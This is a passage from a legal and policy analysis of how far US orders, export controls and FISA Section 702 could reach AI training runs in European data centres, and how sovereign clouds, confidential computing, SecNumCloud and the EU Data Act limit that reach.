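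A company that trains its own models falls almost entirely outside the Act. The Cologne scholars point out that a firm offering storage or processing only to its own parent or subsidiary does not serve the public, so the definition excludes it. When Google trains a model on its own machines, it has no customer whose records the Act could cover. A grand jury could still subpoena Google for the data, but a subpoena, like an order under the Act, would require a criminal investigation.

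Congress could partly solve this problem by making it an offence to train above a threshold without reporting the run. Investigators could then obtain warrants against developers they suspected of hiding a run. Routine inspection of developers who have done nothing wrong would still need a statute that specifies who must be inspected, what they must show and to whom.

### Getting past the presumption

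A new inspection statute would meet the same presumption that defeated the government in Microsoft Ireland, so Congress would have to make clear that it applies abroad. The FRONTIER Act's reference to developers "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" may not be enough. In 1991 the Supreme Court rejected a discrimination claim by an American who had worked in Saudi Arabia for an American-incorporated oil company. It held that the employment law did not cover jobs abroad, even though the law defined commerce broadly enough to include foreign trade. Congress amended the law within the year to cover American citizens working overseas for American employers. It could likewise add a sentence to an AI bill to cover data centres abroad.

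The presumption against extraterritoriality matters less if the duty itself falls inside the United States. If a San Francisco developer must file a report in Washington about its training run in Norway, a court could well treat that as a domestic use of the law. Sending an evaluator into the Norwegian data centre, or making a provider extract data there, is much harder to describe as domestic.

Congress wrote the export-control laws to apply to American goods even after they leave the country, so the November 2026 rule can bind a Malaysian data centre with no American owner. BIS can also attach conditions to an export licence, and an operator that wants the chips has to accept them. US banking regulators already use this approach. Before the Federal Reserve let two Chinese banks open American branches, it required them to consent to the jurisdiction of US courts on US banking law, and in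 2019 an appeals court enforced that consent. BIS could ask for similar consent, along with the on-site reviews that the Validated End User programme already provides for.

This consent, however, binds only the operator that signed it, not the host state or a customer that never agreed to it. The host state's law may still forbid the operator to let inspectors in. If inspectors cannot get in, BIS can withhold the next shipment of chips, which puts pressure on the operator but gives inspectors no data about the run that worried them.

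### Section 702 and foreign intelligence

Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the government can make American communications and cloud companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad, even if those foreigners are not suspected of a crime. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence draw up a certification, valid for up to a year, that sets out what kinds of information intelligence agencies may collect and under what procedures. A special court that sits in secret approves the certification without reviewing each target. The government then sends directives to the companies. The government had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

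The power now clearly covers data centres. In 2022 a company running a data centre for cloud services challenged a directive, arguing that the law applied only to firms with direct access to communications. The surveillance court agreed, and its review court upheld the decision in 2023. Congress responded in 2024 by extending the law to any service provider with access to equipment that can transmit or store communications, with a few exceptions, such as hotels and restaurants. The Cologne scholars say the new wording covers hairdressers and dental practices. They think whether the law reaches servers outside the United States again depends on whether the American company has control.

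Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing directives remain binding until they expire, and that the surveillance court can still hold a company in contempt for disobeying one. The Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, dates the latest certifications to 17 March 2026, so they run until March 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate order for each target, showing probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent.

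Congress may restore the power before then. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which negotiators had not settled by 18 November. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Senator Ron Wyden and other critics oppose a renewal without major reforms and have long sought a warrant requirement. That requirement would protect Americans whose messages the agencies collect incidentally, but would make no difference to a French developer.

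Section 702 is poorly suited to inspecting a foreign training run. The government could probably target the staff of a leading foreign AI laboratory, because the definition of foreign intelligence includes information about a foreign country that relates to US security or foreign affairs. But the agencies select people by telephone number or email address and collect their communications, while a safety inspector wants weights, logs and test results. Because the collection is secret, officials also could not easily confront the developer with their findings or publish them. They could not target an American developer at all.

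If the US government used section 702 to monitor European AI companies, it would considerably damage relations with the EU and give those companies a good reason to stop renting American machines. The EU's highest court struck down two successive agreements on sending personal data to the United States, in 2015 and 2020, and the Cologne scholars attribute both rulings to section 702's failure to meet European standards.

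### When foreign law forbids compliance

A valid US order may require something that is illegal in the country where the data is held. American courts consider the foreign prohibition when they decide whether to issue or enforce the order, and again when they decide whether and how to penalize a company that has not complied, but they do not treat it as an automatic excuse.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Societe Internationale v. Rogers* (1958) shows why the second decision matters. A Swiss holding company had sued to recover property seized by the US government during the Second World War, and the trial court ordered it to produce records from its Swiss bank. Swiss laws on bank secrecy and economic espionage barred the disclosure. The Swiss Federal Attorney also "confiscated" the records. By the Supreme Court's account, this left them at the bank but forbade the bank to pass them on. The trial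 court dismissed the suit because the company had not produced the records.

The Supreme Court agreed that the company controlled the records and that the trial court could order it to produce them. But it found the dismissal too harsh, because the company had tried in good faith to get the records released and could not do more without risking prosecution in Switzerland. The trial could go ahead, and the judge could draw conclusions against the company from the missing evidence.

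Ten years later the Second Circuit was stricter with First National City Bank, which had refused to produce records from its German branch. Disclosure might have exposed the bank to a damages claim from its customer, but it would not have been a crime in Germany. The court weighed the interests of both countries and enforced the order. A cloud provider whose only obstacle to disclosure was a promise to its customer would be in a similar position, and would probably have to break that promise.

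#### The Aérospatiale factors

Courts now generally start from a 1987 Supreme Court case about an aeroplane crash in Iowa. The injured plaintiffs wanted documents from the manufacturers, two companies owned by the French state. French law forbade them to give evidence to foreign courts except through channels such as the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty under which courts request evidence from each other. The Supreme Court held that American judges may use the treaty but do not have to, and that the French prohibition did not take away their power to order production. They should instead weigh the circumstances of each case, a practice known as comity. The Court listed five factors:

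1. How important the information is to the case. A court has more reason to override foreign law for evidence that could decide the outcome than for something merely useful.
2. How specific the request is. Asking for named documents intrudes less than asking for everything on a subject.
3. Whether the information originated in the United States. If it was created abroad, the people concerned had more reason to rely on foreign law.
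4. Whether the government or the other party could get the information in another way, for example through a treaty.
5. Whose important interests would suffer more: those of the United States if the company does not comply, or those of the other country if it does.

Lower courts often add two more factors from *Linde v. Arab Bank*: the hardship that compliance would cause, and whether the company has acted in good faith. They do not score the factors, and the fifth often matters most.

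#### Three Chinese banks

In December 2017 the US government subpoenaed three Chinese banks for records about a Chinese company that it believed was a front for North Korea. Investigators said the company had helped North Korea sell hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of coal and other minerals, and that the income could pay for North Korea's nuclear weapons programme. They did not suspect the banks of a crime. Two of the banks had American branches. The third did not, but it kept accounts at American banks to deal in dollars, and the courts held that these accounts gave them jurisdiction.

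Chinese law allowed the banks to disclose such records only if the United States asked for them under a treaty on mutual legal assistance in criminal cases. The US government declined to ask, because earlier requests had taken a long time and mostly produced nothing. It conceded that the banks would break at least some Chinese laws by complying. China's justice ministry promised in several letters to handle a request promptly.

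According to the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, Judge Beryl Howell considered the five factors and the two from *Linde* and found that comity did not excuse the banks. The ministry's letters did not persuade her, and she gave more weight to the American interest in national security than to China's interest in enforcing its disclosure laws. When the banks still refused, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held them in contempt in April 2019 and fined each $50,000 a day, but suspended the fines while they appealed. The appeals court ruled against the banks that July, finding that Howell had not abused her discretion, according to Justia's *In re: Sealed Case* (2019). The American Law Institute notes that the banks' good faith did not protect them.

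State ownership might not have helped either. In December 2018 the D.C. Circuit, which later heard the banks' appeal, upheld an identical daily fine against a corporation that claimed the immunity of a foreign state. The court set out its full reasons the next month (D.C. Circuit, 2019). A Gulf government's AI company could not count on such a claim to defeat a US order.

The fine itself would be easy for a large cloud company to bear. Take the 20,000-chip rental worked out earlier, which ran for 150 days, and assume a price of $2 per chip per hour:

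20,000 × 24 × 150 × $2 = $144 million.

Over the same 150 days, the fine would total $7.5 million, about 5% of the income. But a judge can raise the fine if the company keeps refusing. The government also had a stronger threat against the bank without an American branch. The Patriot Act allows officials to make American banks close the accounts of a foreign bank that ignores such a subpoena, which would have cut this bank off from dollar payments.

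#### The CLOUD Act's own comity motion

The CLOUD Act created a separate procedure for objecting on grounds of foreign law, but few providers can use it. A provider has 14 days to ask the court to cancel or change an order under the Stored Communications Act. It must reasonably believe that the customer is not a US person and does not live in the United States, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government". The court can cancel the order if it finds that these conditions hold and that the interests of justice require it.

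A government qualifies only if it has an agreement with the United States on access to data, and when the Cologne scholars wrote, only the United Kingdom and Australia had signed one. Microsoft could therefore file the motion to protect a British customer's data under British law, but not a Swedish customer's under Swedish or EU law. The CLOUD Act expressly leaves the ordinary comity analysis in place where its own motion does not apply, so Microsoft could still argue the *Aérospatiale* factors in the Swedish case, though it would have no special statutory right to have the order cancelled. The scholars' conclusion that a company in Germany could not object to an order at all therefore goes too far.

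The motion applies only to orders under the Stored Communications Act, so it could not be used against an inspection mandate under a new statute unless Congress extended it. Section 702 has no equivalent motion.

### How a safety inspection would fare

No American court appears to have weighed these factors for an AI training run. The banks case is the government's best precedent, because the court enforced an order for records held abroad even though the companies were not suspects and complying would breach foreign law. K&L Gates' *D.C. Circuit Upholds Foreign Banks' Contempt for Noncompliance with U.S. Subpoenas* (2019) places future cases on a spectrum from ordinary domestic law enforcement to threats to global security. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon would belong near the global security end. If officials had evidence that a particular run was producing such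 a model, they could make a specific request by naming the cluster and the dates. They could also argue that the weights were essential, because invoices and power readings do not show what a model can do. They could not use a treaty on criminal evidence instead if nobody had committed a crime. An American provider has also chosen to operate under American law, whereas the banks were Chinese.

The developer would reply that the banks case concerned evidence of past transactions in an investigation of likely crimes, while a safety inspection looks for a danger that may not exist. It trained the model in Sweden on data gathered in Europe, and never dealt with an American. A European regulator could examine the model and share its findings, so the case for necessity is much weaker than in the banks case, where years of requests to China had produced little. Sweden and the EU also have a serious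 interest in keeping a company's most valuable trade secret from a government whose own companies compete with the developer. Washington would hardly accept a Beijing order requiring a Chinese cloud company to hand over an American developer's weights on the same reasoning. American judges have sometimes given way to such objections. A law-firm commentary on JD Supra notes that an earlier D.C. Circuit ruling in a criminal investigation went against the government.

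Much would therefore depend on what the government asked for. A court would probably enforce an order for account records and usage measurements from one run that officials had reason to fear, because this data reveals little about the model and the provider already has it. An order for that run's weights could go either way, probably depending on the evidence of danger. The government's position is weakest for a routine demand for the weights of every large run in an allied country, because such a demand is neither specific nor based on any sign of danger.

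Congress could change that balance, because comity guides judges where the law leaves them a choice and they cannot use it to refuse a duty that Congress has clearly imposed. If a statute required American providers to report on runs abroad "notwithstanding any foreign law", a court could hardly refuse to apply it on the ground that Swedish or EU law forbade disclosure. The provider would then have to rely on foreign law when the court set the penalty, as the Swiss company did in *Rogers*, and show that it had sought the host state's permission in good faith. The Supreme Court left room in that case for harsher treatment of a company that had deliberately courted a foreign prohibition to keep its records out of reach. The government could accuse a provider of the same thing if it sold protection from US orders as a feature of its service.

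## What the EU Data Boundary and sovereign clouds rule out

American cloud companies have built products for European customers who worry about US orders. Most of these products are called sovereign clouds, but they differ widely in what they prevent. They rely on four controls: where the data stays, which staff can reach it, who holds the encryption keys, and who owns and runs the operator. The typical buyer is a ministry or hospital that wants to keep its files private, so these controls mostly protect workload content. The provider can usually still see who the customer is and how many chips it uses, which is most of what US rules have so far required.

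### Where the data stays

Microsoft's EU Data Boundary is a commitment to store and process customers' data in the EU or in Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway or Switzerland. Microsoft announced it in 2021 and completed it in three phases, the last of which added technical-support records, according to ITPro's *Microsoft’s EU data boundary project crosses the finish line*. The boundary applies to ordinary Azure regions, so a developer that rents chips from Microsoft in Sweden is covered without moving to a special data centre.

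Microsoft can read data from elsewhere even when it is stored in Sweden. Microsoft's *Continuing data transfers that apply to all EU Data Boundary Services* explains that engineers outside Europe may need remote access to customers' data when automated tools cannot repair a fault. They use locked-down computers, have permission only for the duration of the task, and leave no copy outside the boundary. These are sensible precautions against careless or dishonest employees, but an American court asking whether Microsoft had the practical ability to obtain a file would take them as evidence that it did.

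Customers can add a feature called Customer Lockbox, which makes Microsoft's engineers ask for a customer's approval before they open that customer's data. It applies only to maintenance and support. According to Microsoft's documentation, outside legal demands do not trigger the Azure version.

The boundary also does not cover some of what an inspector would want to know. Microsoft's *Overview of the EU Data Boundary* defines "Customer Data" as what the customer supplies through the service, such as text, images and software, and excludes the "technical settings and resource names" used to configure the service. The code, training data and weights of a training run would presumably count as Customer Data, but the customer's configuration of 2,500 eight-chip machines would not. Microsoft could therefore tell US officials how much computing power a developer had set up in Sweden without breaking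 its promise about data location, unless the record identified a person.

Some operating data still leaves Europe. Azure's machines constantly log their activity, and Microsoft replaces personal details in the logs with pseudonyms. It combines some of these logs worldwide to measure service quality, count users for billing and detect attacks. Customers' own data may also leave in "limited security instances that require a coordinated global response", according to a Microsoft announcement quoted by ITPro.

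A US inspection could not easily rely on this security exception. Microsoft restricts use of the transferred data to detecting, investigating and responding to security incidents, and training a model on machines the developer has paid for is not a security incident. The exception matters more because Microsoft stores its consolidated security logs primarily in the United States, where officials could demand them without having to show that a statute applies abroad, as they could with the account information in the Dublin email case.

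### Which staff can reach it

In June 2025 Microsoft's *Announcing comprehensive sovereign solutions empowering European organizations* introduced Data Guardian, a control on remote access. Microsoft employees living in Europe would approve and watch every remote session by an engineer outside Europe, and a tamper-evident log would record it. That November Microsoft described a slightly weaker arrangement, in which an operator in the EU "can monitor and, if necessary, halt" the session. In February 2026 Microsoft still described Data Guardian as something it would add.

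Data Guardian would let a European employee stop a colleague in the United States from copying a customer's weights. It is less clear whether that employee would defy head office if Microsoft had decided to obey a court order. Data Guardian would not affect account records or usage measurements, which Microsoft needs to run its business.

Amazon has gone further with the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, which it opened in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026. Amazon's *AWS launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and announces expansion across Europe* (2026) describes it as physically and logically separate from the company's other regions. A new German parent company, AWS European Sovereign Cloud GmbH, has three subsidiaries that employ the operators, own the infrastructure and hold the security certificates. According to AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, only EU residents working in the EU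 run the service, and AWS is gradually moving to a staff of only EU citizens.

AWS (2025) promises, in the addendum that every customer of this cloud accepts, that its staff outside the EU have "no technical means" of reaching customers' content or "Customer-Created Metadata". This metadata includes the labels, permissions and system configurations that customers set up, so the promise is broader than Microsoft's. The promise does not seem to cover invoices and meter readings, which are AWS's own records. AWS keeps them in a separate European billing system, which its European staff can presumably read. When AWS refers officials to a customer, it may also give them the customer's basic contact details.

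If Amazon's head office received an order for a customer's content, it would have to ask the German company for the data. Under German law, the owners of a GmbH can normally instruct its managing directors, though the directors need not obey an instruction to break the law. AWS has given the directors and an advisory board extra rights in the company's articles of association. At least two of the board's five members must have no affiliation with Amazon. AWS promises customers 12 months' notice of material changes to the articles, unless a change is "necessary to comply with applicable law".

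The addendum also lets AWS move content out of the EU to comply with "a valid and binding order of a governmental body", which need not be European. AWS must first try to redirect the officials to the customer, notify the customer if it legally can, and use all valid legal means to challenge an order that conflicts with EU law. If these steps fail, it will disclose only the minimum necessary. A US statute that made providers report routinely on training runs would fit this clause badly, because a general duty is not an order for a particular customer's content. AWS could reasonably insist on a separate order each time.

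### Who holds the keys

A cloud service normally encrypts a stored file with a data key, then encrypts that key with a master key. External key management keeps the master key in a tamper-resistant device on the customer's premises or with a third party. To open the file, the service has to send the encrypted data key to the device and get it back decrypted. The customer can log these requests and refuse them. Microsoft announced this option for Azure in June 2025, and CCS Insight's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud Launch* describes an equivalent at AWS. According to Cloud Landscape's *S3NS (Thales Trusted Cloud)*, Google's French partner S3NS sells a version for ordinary Google Cloud regions in France, Belgium and the Netherlands, with a central log of all decryption requests.

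This works well for stored files, such as the weights of a finished model, which would be useless to US officials once the customer disconnected its key device. During a training run, however, the chips need readable weights, because methods for calculating with encrypted numbers are far too slow for training a large model. The rented machines therefore have to hold readable weights in memory throughout the run, which lasted 150 days in the 20,000-chip example. If the customer withdrew its master key on day 100, the service could not open any more files, but the weights already in memory would stay readable until the machines stopped.

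The AWS hosts that keep staff out of customers' memory use a design called Nitro. AWS hired the security firm NCC Group to review it and says the firm confirmed that staff have no way to access that memory. All the rented machines in the European Sovereign Cloud use Nitro. But AWS writes the Nitro software, so the customer has to trust that AWS will not change it.

### Protecting data while the chips work on it

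Confidential computing shifts most of that trust from the cloud company to the chip makers. The server's main processor encrypts the memory of the customer's virtual machine with a key that never leaves the processor, so the provider's software can access only encrypted data. Nvidia extended this protection to AI chips with the H100. In confidential mode, the H100 blocks anything outside the customer's virtual machine from reading the chip's memory, and data is encrypted as it moves between the chip and the main processor.

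Before sending anything valuable, the customer requests attestation from both chips, a signed statement of what hardware they are and what software they are running. If the signatures are valid, the customer's own key device sends the data key to the protected machine through the provider, which cannot read it. The customer can therefore keep control of its keys and keep its data protected while the machine processes it.

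Confidential mode slows a single chip only slightly. Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested H100s running language models and found that it slowed typical requests by less than 7%, and the largest models hardly at all. Most of the delay comes from encrypting data on its way into and out of the chip, and a large model spends much more time computing than moving data. The delay can be much larger when training is spread across many chips, because they exchange corrections in every cycle and have to encrypt and check everything they exchange. When Lee and colleagues (2025) trained on four protected chips, each cycle took about eight times as long on average.

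Newer hardware reduces this problem by encrypting the direct links between chips. In January 2026 Nvidia announced that its Vera Rubin systems would protect all 72 chips in a rack together. A cluster of 20,000 chips would fill about 278 such racks, and the developer would still have to protect traffic between racks. Cloud companies have also been slow to offer this protection at scale. Azure's first confidential H100 machines, released in 2024, had one chip each. For now, a developer can protect stored weights much more easily than the weights of a large run in progress.

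The most serious known attacks require physical access to the server, which the provider has. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They built a device for less than $1,000 that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory, and used it to extract the secret keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations. They could then make an unprotected machine, including one with Nvidia chips, pass for a protected one. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside what their products are meant to prevent, so the customer still has to trust the data centre's staff not to tamper with the machines. That reliance on staff makes the AWS staffing rules more useful than they look on their own, because anyone ordered to open a server in Brandenburg would be subject to German and EU law.

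The chip makers are another weak point. Nvidia, Intel and AMD are American companies that sign the firmware their chips accept as genuine. If a US court ordered one of them to sign an altered version, the customer's checks could still pass after the protection was gone. American law has not settled whether a court can order this. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order for Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the FBI withdrew after finding another way into the phone. AWS could face a similar order over its Nitro software.

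Confidential computing hides little about the size of a run. The provider still assigns the machines, bills for the hours, and measures power and network traffic. The provider does lose some finer readings, such as memory in use, because the software that reports them runs inside the customer's protected machine. The classifier that Rahman and Tajdari built on nine such readings would have less data. A current probe like the one that Gargiulo and Kulp clamped around a power cable would still work.

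### Who owns and runs the operator

In 2015 Microsoft tried giving a European company control of customers' data. european.cloud's *Microsoft Cloud for Sovereignty* describes the service, Microsoft Cloud Deutschland, which had data centres in Frankfurt and Magdeburg. T-Systems, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, acted as trustee and controlled all access to the data, including access by Microsoft. If an American court had ordered Microsoft to ask for a file, T-Systems could have refused.

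Microsoft closed the service in 2021. According to european.cloud, the trustee made it expensive and delayed new features, and demand was lower than expected. Many customers preferred ordinary Azure once it met European data-protection requirements. The model therefore seems to have failed commercially, and no American court appears to have tested whether it worked legally.

Google has revived the idea with S3NS, a joint venture majority-owned by the French defence and electronics company Thales. Google supplies the technology, and S3NS runs it on separate infrastructure under the name PREMI3NS. Patience (2026), in *S3NS & Sovereignty*, puts Google's stake at about 20% and reports that Google's staff have no access to the service. S3NS's managers said they would reject US government requests for data. An order to Google for a customer's weights should therefore produce nothing. The same appears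 to be true of account records and usage measurements, though S3NS itself still has them.

Software updates remain a possible way in, because they come from Google. Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification* says that S3NS diverts each update to a quarantine system that contains no customer data. There it takes the program files apart, runs security checks and compares the new version's behaviour with the old one's before deciding whether to install it. S3NS also has access to the source code. But it updates about five million components a year, so the checks must be largely automatic, and a well-hidden change might get through.

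Microsoft now supplies its technology to two independent operators, Bleu and Delos. Orange Business describes Bleu as a fifty-fifty venture of the French companies Orange and Capgemini. *Le cloud Bleu est là* (Clapaud, 2026) reported that Bleu became generally available in October 2026 with several dozen services. Delos, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP, serves Germany's public sector. According to BTW Media, Delos owns the infrastructure and runs the platform with staff from the German company Arvato Systems. european.cloud's *Delos Cloud* says that Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, monitors and controls the telemetry that leaves the system. This control can keep even usage measurements from Microsoft.

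Bleu and Delos Cloud both still depend on Microsoft. Abilian, which has scored several European clouds for sovereignty, notes that Bleu needs Microsoft for its core software and updates. The US government could threaten to forbid Microsoft to supply those updates, though this would not let it read a customer's workload. In November 2025 Delos Cloud signed an agreement with Microsoft to keep services running if sanctions restrict Microsoft's cloud in Europe, and another with Bleu on mutual help in a crisis. Converge Digest reports that Orange's business division is moving 70% of its internal IT to Bleu but keeping critical data on its own platform, Cloud Avenue. It made that choice before Bleu had completed its French security qualification.

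A customer can also operate the cloud software itself. Microsoft's Azure Local runs on machines in the customer's building or in a partner's data centre. In its disconnected version, which ITPro has reported is generally available, the management system runs there too. Microsoft would know who had bought this version, and perhaps how many machines the licence covered, but it would not host the workload or have live usage data, so an inspector would have to approach the developer or whoever hosted the machines.

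| Control | Account records | Usage measurements | Workload content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage in Europe | Open to the provider | Open, with some logs sent to the US | Open when a repair requires access |
| European staff | Open | Open, at least to staff in Europe | Closed to staff abroad |
| Customer-held keys | Open | Open | Stored files closed, running work open |
| Confidential computing | Open | Mostly open | Closed, unless an attack succeeds |
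| Independent European operator | Closed to the US company, open to the operator | Closed to the US company, open to the operator | Closed to the US company |
| Disconnected private cloud | Purchase records only | Closed | Closed |

### How France and the Commission judge independence

France has made ownership a formal test. Its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards a qualification called SecNumCloud, which some public bodies and critical companies must look for when they choose a cloud. Version 3.2 has 276 requirements in 15 chapters, by Patience's count, and most concern ordinary security. A chapter on foreign law sets the qualification apart. The operator must have its headquarters in the EU. According to Forrester's *S3NS Summit Highlights Sovereignty And Trusted Cloud Progress*, a single non-EU company may hold at most 24% of the operator's capital or voting rights, and all non-EU companies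 together at most 39%. Non-EU companies also may not have a veto or appoint most of the board.

The AWS European Sovereign Cloud could not qualify under these rules, because Amazon owns all of it. Google's stake of about 20% in S3NS is within the limit, and PREMI3NS qualified on 17 December 2025. Bleu has no American shareholder, but in June 2026 Abilian still listed Bleu's qualification as a goal.

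SecNumCloud also requires that a non-EU supplier have no technical means of obtaining the data, because limits on share ownership would not help much if an American supplier could log in to the system. The data includes technical records about customers, such as their identities and infrastructure logs, so the rule covers all three layers of visibility. ANSSI's auditors check the operator every year and carry out a full review every three years.

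France's SecNumCloud certificate cannot limit what an American court may order, but it can make the order useless, because the American supplier has nothing to hand over and the court may lack jurisdiction over the operator. The French government went further in a written answer to a question in the Assemblée nationale, saying that SecNumCloud ensures operators are not subject to extraterritorial laws. Orange Business claims that it confers immunity from FISA and the CLOUD Act. Abilian was more cautious in its assessment of S3NS, giving the company 167 out of 167 for operating under EU law but 125 out of 167 for its exposure to foreign laws, because its structure shields it without guaranteeing absolute immunity.

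Abilian's scores follow the Cloud Sovereignty Framework, which the European Commission published in October 2025 for its own purchases. The framework has eight objectives, and each bid receives a level from 0 to 4 on every one of them. Level 2 means that EU law applies and can be enforced but that the service still depends substantially on non-EU suppliers. Level 4 means complete EU control. The Commission can reject a bid that falls below the minimum level on any objective. It then ranks the rest by a weighted score:

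| Objective | Weight |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 20% |
| Strategic control, including ownership | 15% |
| Operations | 15% |
| Technology | 15% |
| Law and jurisdiction | 10% |
| Data and AI | 10% |
| Security and compliance | 10% |
| Environmental sustainability | 5% |

The weighted score is a poor measure of protection against US orders. A provider with no points for law and jurisdiction and full marks elsewhere would score 90, while one that was fully protected by law but earned only half the points for supply chain and technology would score 82.5. The levels for jurisdiction, data and operations are more useful to customers who care mainly about foreign access. SecNumCloud is stricter on this question because a service either meets its ownership rules or fails.

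### Where a large training run would fit

The best-protected clouds are mostly unsuitable for frontier training. Microsoft says only public-sector and critical-infrastructure customers may use Bleu and Delos, so a commercial AI developer would normally be excluded. S3NS is open to more customers and rents out H100s in groups of eight. It does not appear to have published how many it owns, and nothing suggests that it has anywhere near 20,000. When Patience's report came out in March 2026, S3NS was still waiting for ANSSI to approve its confidential virtual machines. Thales and Google are preparing a similar service in Germany. Bechtle, one of its distributors, expects it to become generally available at the end of 2026.

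Azure Local is open to any company, and in November 2025 Microsoft raised its limit from 16 servers to "hundreds". It also added support for Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, a chip that can perform roughly 500 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, about half as many as an H100. Suppose a developer ran 500 servers with eight of these chips each and kept them 40% busy:

4,000 × 500 trillion × 0.40 = 8 × 10¹⁷ operations per second.

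A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about four years. That estimate is optimistic, because this chip lacks the fast direct links that large training runs use. Microsoft markets the system mainly for running finished models, which it would do well.

AWS could in principle build a large training cluster in Brandenburg. InfoQ's *AWS Launches European Sovereign Cloud amid Questions about U.S. Legal Jurisdiction* (2026) puts its investment at €7.8 billion, but Amazon has said it will spread this over the years to 2040, which averages less than €500 million a year. At about $30,000 each, 20,000 H100s would cost about $600 million, excluding the buildings and the network.

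Ordinary cloud regions are where large numbers of AI chips are available. Microsoft said in 2024 that it would install 20,000 advanced AI chips in Sweden, which lies inside the EU Data Boundary. A European developer that wants both scale and local ownership can also avoid American cloud providers, as the French company Mistral has tried to do. Mistral announced in June 2025 that it would build its own cloud near Paris with 18,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. A developer that stays with an American provider will probably train under the weaker protections, with a promise about data location, some control over its stored files and little to hide the training run while it is in progress.

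### The dispute over American ownership

On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without France's agreement. Carniaux, who was under oath, said that he could not, but added that it had never happened. Critics have cited his answer ever since. european.cloud cites it in its account of Microsoft's products, and the news article *AWS parades orgs that took up its offer for Euro Sovereign Cloud* cites it too and notes that the same American rules apply to AWS.

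Microsoft has since defended its record without offering the guarantee. In its account of digital sovereignty in Switzerland, Microsoft says that it discloses data only when the law compels it and will challenge every request for business or public-sector data where it has a lawful basis. It says disclosures of foreign companies' content to US law enforcement amount to 0.008% of all the demands it receives, or one in 12,500. Microsoft also promises to compensate its customers' users if a disclosure violates the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. AWS reports that it has disclosed no business or government content stored outside the United States to the US government since it began publishing the figure in 2020.

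These figures are much less useful for predicting how an inspection mandate would work than for reassuring a company that fears a criminal investigation. Hardly any past demands can have concerned AI training, and a new statute could require reports about every large run. Microsoft's figure covers demands from law enforcement but not from intelligence agencies. Both companies count only disclosures of content, so a provider could hand over a customer's name and chip hours without affecting either number. Microsoft stresses that the CLOUD Act does not let the government obtain foreign companies' trade secrets for economic espionage. A safety inspection would have a different purpose, but inspectors might still demand the developer's weights, which are probably its most valuable trade secret.

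Critics rely on the control test, which would cover whatever Amazon's German company can read. They argue that data centres in Germany and European staff only add steps to the process. Some smaller European cloud companies call the American offerings "sovereignty-washing". Rich Mogull, chief analyst of the Cloud Security Alliance, instead calls the service a "tremendous advancement" in *AWS Launches European Sovereign Cloud* (2026), but he tells companies that they need to know its limits.

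The critics are right about account records and usage measurements, which an American provider needs for billing and which encryption cannot hide from it. They are largely right about location and staffing too, although European employees who refuse to break the law could delay an order and strengthen the company's argument in court. Their case is weaker for content that the provider cannot read. AWS points out that it can respond to a legal request only "where we have the technical ability to do so". Owning the German company would not give Amazon a customer's keys. A developer that used confidential computing correctly and kept its own keys would be better protected on AWS than with a European provider whose staff could read everything, at least until a court ordered AWS or a chip maker to alter the system.

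American providers also argue that European ownership offers less protection than it seems. Microsoft says that the CLOUD Act applies to any company with "minimum" contacts with the US economy, including foreign companies that only offer services there over the internet. Thales and SAP both do a great deal of business in the United States. But the Supreme Court's Daimler ruling suggests that jurisdiction over Thales's American sales does not automatically extend to a training run in France. European ownership therefore does not give complete immunity, but S3NS is still less exposed than AWS, which has an American parent.

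The critical essay *AWS European Sovereign Cloud* (2026) describes the result as an "impossible position", in which AWS violates EU law if it obeys a US order and faces US penalties if it refuses. The customer's contract has little bearing on that conflict, because AWS's addendum allows it to disclose data under a binding order once its challenges have failed, and Microsoft likewise reserves the right to disclose what the law compels. A developer that wants to stop such a disclosure has to rely on European legislation.

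## How the EU Data Act and the GDPR limit foreign access

Two EU regulations limit what a cloud provider may hand to a foreign government. The GDPR protects personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Article 32 of the European Parliament and Council's *Data Act* (2023), which has applied since 12 September 2025, protects other data that providers hold in the EU. Neither regulation forbids disclosure altogether. How far they would obstruct a US inspection mandate depends partly on wording that no court appears to have interpreted yet.

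### The five paragraphs of Article 32

Article 32(1) of the Data Act requires providers to take "all adequate technical, organisational and legal measures" to stop foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU, if this would conflict with EU law or the law of the member state concerned. The European Parliament and Council gave encryption, frequent audits, security certification and changes to company policies as examples. Microsoft therefore has to prepare before it receives any order. But Article 32 does not itself make a customer's data secret, because the duty applies only if disclosure would conflict with another European rule.

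The Act's preamble lists fundamental rights, national security and defence, trade secrets, intellectual property, and contractual promises of confidentiality as possible sources of conflict. Trade-secret law is the most obvious one for model weights. Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, a company may not disclose a trade secret in breach of a duty of confidentiality unless EU or national law requires or allows it. A US order does not meet that exception. A provider could argue that the customer had agreed to the disclosure, since AWS and Microsoft both reserve the right to disclose what the law compels. The customer could reply that paragraph 1 requires providers to use their contracts to prevent conflicting access, so a clause permitting that access is no defence.

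The conflict would be clearer in some member states. France's 1968 law, which the aircraft makers relied on in the Iowa crash case, makes it a crime to send foreign authorities economic or technical information as evidence except through treaty channels.

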